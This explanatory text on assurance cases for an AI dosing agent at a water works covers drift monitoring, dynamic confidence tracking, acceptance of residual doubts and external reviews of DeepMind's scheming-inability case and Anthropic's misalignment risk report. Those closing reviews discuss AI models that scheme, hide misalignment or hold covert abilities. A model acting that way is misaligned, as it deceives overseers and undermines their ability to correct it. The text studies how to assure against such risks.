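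The engineers can avoid this by restarting at £1 every week. But each restart creates another chance of a false alarm, so they might also raise the threshold to £1,000. The chance of a false alarm in a year is then at most $52/1000$, or about 5 per cent, and the test would usually detect such a flood within about a week.

This bet loses money if the errors become unusually *small*, as they might if a meter keeps repeating the same value. To catch that too, the engineers can put half the money on small errors, because the sum of two fair games is still fair. A gradual change is harder to catch, since the new errors slowly become part of the record that later ones are compared with. A single disastrous dose also won't reveal the problem on its own, because one error can at most triple the total.

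An alarm shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters, as in Lee's supply-chain study. Algae that arrive every summer could set it off. The test can also miss a drastic change, as in Hallberg Szabadváry's example. The solvent might not affect the chlorine errors.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

Someone has to connect these indicators to the assurance case, or a claim could remain marked as supported long after its evidence no longer holds. A dynamic assurance case takes in new evidence and live data while the system is running. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) develops a method, Certus, for assessing how much confidence such a case deserves at any moment.

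In Certus, engineers express belief in words, such as "very high belief that this claim is true", which the software represents as ranges with blurred edges. They write rules for how belief in one claim affects belief in the claims above it. A rule can also depend on an indicator's value, on whether a piece of evidence is available, or on a defeater. The engineers set the level of belief needed to deploy the system. They then set criteria for continued operation, monitor the level of belief and decide how to respond if it falls.

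For H, the owner might write that belief is high if operators approved no planted proposals in the past year, moderate if they approved one, and low if they approved more. A cautious rule gives the top claim the lowest belief among H, A and N. A second miss would then lower belief in the whole case the same day rather than at the annual review.

Automatic updates can also make people overconfident. If every quiet month raised belief in A, the case would look strongest just before the first successful attack. Since tests can refute A but not confirm it, the owner could write rules that let the indicator lower belief in A but never raise it. The rules could also lower belief in A when the last report from hired attackers is more than a year old.

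Diemert evaluated Certus through a series of analyses and a case study, checking, among other things, how stable the results are, how sensitive they are to changes and whether the method can handle large arguments. These properties are necessary, but they don't show that the beliefs people enter are right. A dynamic case also can't respond to a danger for which it has no indicator.

### Who may accept a doubt

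Barrett and colleagues point out that the executives who decide whether to deploy an AI system or shut it down may have little technical background. They recommend showing confidence visually where possible. A diagram with H marked in red is easier to grasp than a table of probabilities, but the executive also needs to know whether red means that tests have failed or that no test is possible.

The engineers who built the gate shouldn't be the ones to accept the doubts about it, because they have an interest in finishing the project. Operators can't reasonably accept a doubt about their own attention for everyone else. The owner has the authority to switch the agent off and can accept a risk to the company's money. But the residents are the ones who would get sick, so someone who represents them, such as a public regulator, should be able to refuse the risk to their health.

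Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no one, however senior, should accept certain doubts. An assessor who finds the justification for a step slightly weak may sometimes record this as a residual doubt. But if the assessor suspects that the step is wrong, someone has to investigate and remove the doubt.

For example, an assessor might suspect that the gate would execute last week's approval a second time. The dose was safe when the operator approved it but may be harmful now. If the gate did this, the proof's step from "the change carried a valid approval" to "the operator approved the change" would be wrong. Engineers can test for this in an afternoon, so there is no good reason to accept the risk untested.

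### The sentencing statement

In Assurance 2.0, an assessor finishes by writing a sentencing statement, which records a judgement and the reasons for it. The assessor has to understand the developers' work well enough to challenge it, but doesn't repeat it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow three verdicts: the system is adequately safe, it is unsafe, or the case is insufficient for a judgement. With the third, an assessor doesn't have to call a system unsafe just because nobody has shown that it is safe, which is useful when a premise can't be tested.

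They suggest seven headings for the reasons. At the water works, an assessor might complete them like this:

| The assessor declares | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| An understanding of the decision and what is at stake | A wrong dose could injure much of the town |
| An understanding of the system | The agent can reach the pumps only through the gate and the limiter |
| A clear line of reasoning from evidence to claim | The derivation is valid, but needs H, A and N |
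| Whether the evidence is sufficient | Sufficient for a miss rate of 1 in 100 on tested kinds of overdose; insufficient for other kinds |
| Active exploration of doubts | The tree lists 13 doubts, of which engineers have removed 3 |
| What evidence could disprove the judgement | Two approvals of planted proposals in a year; an approval missing from the operator's list; an unlisted substance in the water |
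| Attention to biases and fallacies | The engineers who designed the screen also chose the tests, so an outsider added 50 more |

Anyone can sign "I have considered biases" without having done so, but specific entries make this harder. The entry about disproof is especially valuable because the owner can turn it directly into indicators.

The suggested headings don't include one for accepted doubts. The owner could add a line such as "I accept the open doubts about H until 30 June 2027 or the agent's next version, whichever comes first." With an end date, someone has to decide again even if none of the review triggers on the Defeater Cards has occurred.

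### When to refuse or narrow the use

An owner should refuse a use if the possible harm is irreversible, a warning would come too late and no barrier limits the damage. Suppose the agent's supplier offers a version that can propose chemicals the plant has never used. Nobody has tested the operators on such proposals, the meters may not detect a mistake, and 5 kilograms of an unfamiliar chemical could be far more dangerous than 5 kilograms of chlorine. The agent has never proposed anything harmful of this kind, but that isn't a reason to accept the uncertainty.

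Often the owner can narrow the use instead. Hidden tests covered the kinds of overdose that make up 12 of the 20 each year. If these are the ones that involve chlorine, the gate can reject every proposal for another chemical. With the limiter, the expected number of harmful doses a year from the agent's proposals is then

$$12\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{400}=0.0003.$$

Without this restriction, the data were consistent with any value from 0.0003 to 0.0203. The restriction removes the uncertainty about untested kinds of overdose, but staff have to set the other doses by hand.

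Refusing the agent also has risks, because people make mistakes when they set doses without it. Suppose the owner estimates from similar plants' records that the old system causes one harmful dose in 200 years, or 0.005 a year. The unrestricted agent might then be about 17 times safer than the old system or 4 times more dangerous. An owner who compares only the averages could choose either option with equal confidence. Starting with chlorine alone gives the town some of the possible benefit while the owner tests operators on the other chemicals.

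### Two reviews from 2026

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case, and they reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

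Google DeepMind had identified several defeaters itself and called them important, but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the residual risks acceptable, though it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody can accept residual risks while defeaters remain unmitigated.

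The case also doesn't record who made what decision, so a reader can't tell whether it played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini or was only research. If it was only research, the company may not have accepted anything based on it, and the criticism is less serious.

One of the case's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found that only an intuitive analogy supported it, and looked for counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike failure is enough to refute the premise as stated. Both events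 were already public when the case appeared, so finding these counterexamples required no testing.

The reviewers also wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They noted that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case assumes are absent, because those abilities make a product more useful. These premises need an indicator more than most, because the developer relying on them is also trying to make them false.

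Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a broader argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Among other things, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that the company's threat analysis is sufficient. The last claim resembles N, because it means that nothing important is missing.

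Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result from such methods is therefore weak evidence, by the same reasoning that applies to the operator's known tests.

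The review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had no power to refuse deployment.

The reason for accepting a conclusion affects how long the acceptance should last. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the acceptance should end when their abilities grow, even if nothing else changes. The same would apply to the water works if last year passed safely because the agent proposed few harmful doses, and not because operators caught them. The owner would then need to track the number of harmful proposals, and decide again for a more capable agent. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models might already have stronger covert abilities than the company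 believes. An indicator based on measured ability could therefore warn too late.
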